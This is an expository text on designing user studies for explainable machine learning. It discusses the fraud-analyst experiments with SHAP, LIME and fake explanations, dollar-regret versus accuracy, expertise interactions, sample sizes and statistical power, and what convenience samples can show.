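*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports a second experiment with the same three analysts and the same retailer. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work. The analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they normally can. Each condition had 500 payments. Two conditions used fake explanations, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant features, such as the last digits of an internet address.

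The biggest change was in the measure of success. Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but a retailer loses far more by approving a fraudulent $900 payment than by blocking a legitimate $20 one. The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Let B be the value of the legitimate payments that the analysts blocked, F the value of the fraudulent ones they approved, and L the value of all legitimate payments. With the researchers' estimates of the costs,

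regret = (0.8 · B + 3 · F) / (4 · L)

The 4 includes future purchases by a satisfied customer. The 0.8 is low because many blocked customers pay another way or come back later.

If three of 20 $100 payments are fraudulent, an analyst who blocks two legitimate payments and approves one fraudulent one has an accuracy of 85% and a regret of (160 + 300) / 6,800, or 6.8%. An analyst who blocks no legitimate payments but approves two fraudulent ones has a higher accuracy, 90%, but also a higher regret of 600 / 6,800, or 8.8%.

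| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Regret (lower is better) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 seconds |
| Data and risk score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 seconds |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 seconds |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 seconds |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 seconds |
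| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 seconds |

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance here. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any of the seven conditions. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret.

None of the explanations significantly changed regret compared with the score alone. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP (p = .01) and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = .03), a drawback in a job where speed counts. The fake explanations led to about the same regret as the real ones.

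Amarasinghe and colleagues call this a drastically different conclusion from the earlier one, and write that the 2021 paper attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to the explanations. But in that paper, Jesus and colleagues state that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The main finding is therefore the same in both experiments, that explanations did not clearly improve decisions once the analysts had the score. The results differ more on the score itself, since accuracy was lower with it in the first experiment and higher with it in the second. In the second, the analysts approved 81% of payments with the score and 72% without it, and approving more raises accuracy when most payments are legitimate.

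The second experiment's results are also uncertain. At a 15% fraud rate, each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations. A gap of that size could be due to chance or to serious harm from the explanations. The order of the conditions may also have affected the results, because the analysts always worked without explanations first.

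The results from three people apply quite well to this retailer, because they were all the analysts available for the job. Each worked in every condition, so their personal habits largely cancel out of the comparisons. But three people are too few to show how much the effect of an explanation varies from one analyst to another. If an explanation slowed them by 5, 15 and 25 seconds, the average would be 15, but the 95% interval for analysts in general would run from about −10 to +40 seconds, however many payments each had reviewed.

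Neither experiment included rules or concepts. They are evidence about importance scores for people who know a great deal about fraud.

### The same explanations for experts and non-experts

The claim that rules help non-experts more than experts describes an interaction, meaning that the effect of the type of explanation depends on the person's expertise. To test it, researchers would have to give both groups both kinds of explanation on the same task. Furby and colleagues studied doctors and lay people but gave them different tasks.

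Only three of the 68 studies in Müller's review directly compared people with different levels of expertise, one in the subject and two in AI. In the study of subject expertise, the more expert radiologists diagnosed fractures better with detailed saliency maps than with coarse ones. For the less expert radiologists, colour mattered instead, and they did better with ordinary heat maps than with maps that used red and blue to mark whether a fracture was present. In one of the AI studies, experts relied on the maps more than less experienced people did when looking for a model's bugs. In the other, AI experts gained no more from the maps than lay people did on a simple classification task.

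*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) compared text, SHAP charts and graphs as explanations. Experts understood text better than graphs, but the study found no such difference for non-experts. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings that lay users do better with text than with visual explanations, as in an experiment by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021).

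The two results may conflict less than they seem to. As with LIME and anchors in 2020, finding a significant effect in one case but not the other does not show that the effects differ. The non-experts may have had a similar advantage with text, but the study may have been too small to detect it.

Researchers can also study expertise by varying the task instead of the people. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) describes a comparison of several types of explanation on reoffending, a subject people know something about, and on the type of forest on a piece of land, which few people know about. Expertise appeared to change how well the explanations worked. But the two tasks also differ in their data and difficulty, which could have affected the results, just as other differences between the groups could in a comparison of doctors with students.

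These comparisons all concern how explanations look or which subject they cover. None tests whether a person's training in machine learning changes how valuable rules are compared with importance scores. Ma also observes that, at least up to 2022, researchers had studied rules less than importance scores or examples.

### How many people it would take

In the 2018 poll, 21 of 26 students preferred anchors to LIME, or 81%. A 95% interval for the true share among such students contains every value π for which

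|0.81 − π| ≤ 1.96 · √(π(1 − π) / 26)

That gives a range from about 62% to 91%. Even 62% is a majority, so the preference was probably not due to chance in which students took part. But the interval accounts only for chance in drawing 26 people from a population of similar students. Among people who have never heard of a classifier, the true share could be 40% without making the calculation wrong.

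For comparisons between groups, the usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. With n people per group, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly

2.8 · √(2 / n) standard deviations.

With 20 people per group, Delaunay's experiment could reliably detect a difference between two kinds of explanation only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that is a difference of 18 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would require about 63 people per group.

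Smaller effects sometimes reach significance in small samples, but mostly when chance has exaggerated them. This is one reason to distrust a large effect from a small study, even when its p-value is low.

Detecting an interaction takes many more people than detecting an overall difference of the same size. Suppose N people take part, half of them with machine-learning training, and half of each group see rules while the rest see importance scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of their results. The overall difference between rules and scores compares two groups of N/2, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction is the advantage of rules among the untrained minus the advantage among the trained. It combines four averages, each from only N/4 people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N.

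When the standard error is twice as large, a study needs four times as many people to reach the same precision. With a standard deviation of 20 points, about 125 people are enough to detect an overall difference of 10 points between rules and scores. Detecting that rules help untrained people 10 points more than they help trained people would take about 500, and detecting a 5-point gap of this kind would take about 2,000. It would be hard to find 1,000 people with machine-learning training who are willing to sit through an experiment, though recruiting 1,000 crowdworkers is easy enough.

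The existing comparisons are tiny by this standard. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), ten novices and ten experts used the same three explanations in a tool for building models without programming. Five people in each group saw the explanations one after another, and the other five saw them together. An interaction between expertise and presentation would have had to be about 2.5 standard deviations to be detected reliably. A study this small can help find where people get stuck, but it can't show whether novices and experts need different explanations.

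### Finding an explanation easy and using it well

The claim that rules serve non-experts better can be about user experience, meaning that people find rules easier, like them more or feel more confident. It can also be about performance, meaning that people predict the model's output more accurately or make better decisions. A study can find one of these benefits without the other.

With real explanations, the fraud analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often than with the risk score alone (p < .001), but their decisions were no better. With the fake explanations, they noticed that the information was poor and reported less confidence, and did no worse. Müller notes a similar pattern in research on saliency maps, which have often raised people's trust in a model without improving how well people and model perform together. In the experiment by Szymanski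 and colleagues, the lay users preferred the visual explanations, although they did worse with them.

User experience still matters, since people will stop reading explanations that annoy them. It can also reveal defects in the explanations. In the first fraud experiment, LIME got the worst ratings for helping analysts decide faster. Jesus and colleagues think this was because its explanations hardly varied. They used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 90% of them.

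Results from people with training are weak evidence about how lay people experience an explanation. Some of the performance may carry over to lay people, because a precise rule works for anyone who applies it correctly. But how easy an explanation feels depends on what the reader already knows. A student who has fitted a linear model sees "−0.09" and understands that the feature pushed the prediction the other way, while someone else may wonder how income can be negative. On the other hand, lay people may be more unsettled than students by a rule that gives no answer for most applicants.

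Trained people also find it hard to guess what others will understand. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) asked 124 participants in a graduate course that covered machine learning to design explanations of a device that screens for diabetic eye disease, for readers who included nurses and patients. The participants had attended two lectures and a lab session on explanation techniques, and the task was designed to take about eight hours. Most could use the software, but the researchers judged most of the explanations ineffective and largely inscrutable to non-technical users. No nurses or patients tested the explanations, so this too is a judgement by specialists. Liao and colleagues asked both specialists in explainable AI and crowdworkers what makes a good explanation, and found that the two groups ranked the criteria differently.

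### What convenient samples are good for

Experiments with students or crowdworkers can still be useful. These participants are quick and cheap to recruit, and researchers can vary one thing at a time. The second fraud experiment required 3,500 decisions at about a minute each, or roughly 60 hours of work by professionals whom the retailer needed elsewhere. Few research groups can arrange that for every new method.

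Studies with crowdworkers are most useful for testing how an explanation works on people. The exact percentages in *Rules or Weights?* may apply only to the crowdworkers and mushroom task it used, but loan officers presumably also find it hard to remember a decision tree's thresholds.

Studies with convenience samples can also rule a method out. If trained students with clear instructions and plenty of time can't use an explanation, there is little reason to expect that untrained people could. The students' failure is therefore better evidence about untrained people than their success would be. This argument doesn't work for every group, though. If a crowdworker gets nothing from the concept "plaque", that is no evidence that a dermatologist would get nothing from it.

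A null result is a good reason to drop a method only if the study was precise enough to rule out a useful gain. LIME had no clear effect on film reviews in the 2020 experiment, but the interval included a gain of 10 points, which most designers would want. Suppose researchers decide in advance that a gain of less than 5 points isn't worth the effort. With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 4 points. If the groups then score the same, the researchers can reasonably drop the method.

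Peters and Carman accept small samples for early, exploratory work, but they found that description in only 11 of the 220 papers they reviewed. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that results from simplified tasks and stand-in users do not carry over to real use. Their argument seems reasonable for decisions like those of the fraud analysts. As a middle course, Liao and colleagues suggest building the simplified task around whatever matters most in the real one. If loan officers mainly need to know when to distrust the model, an experimenter could show crowdworkers an explanation of a prediction about an applicant and ask whether that prediction is likely to be uncertain. This would test whether the explanation helps people make a judgment that loan officers need to make, although it would not test loan officers themselves.
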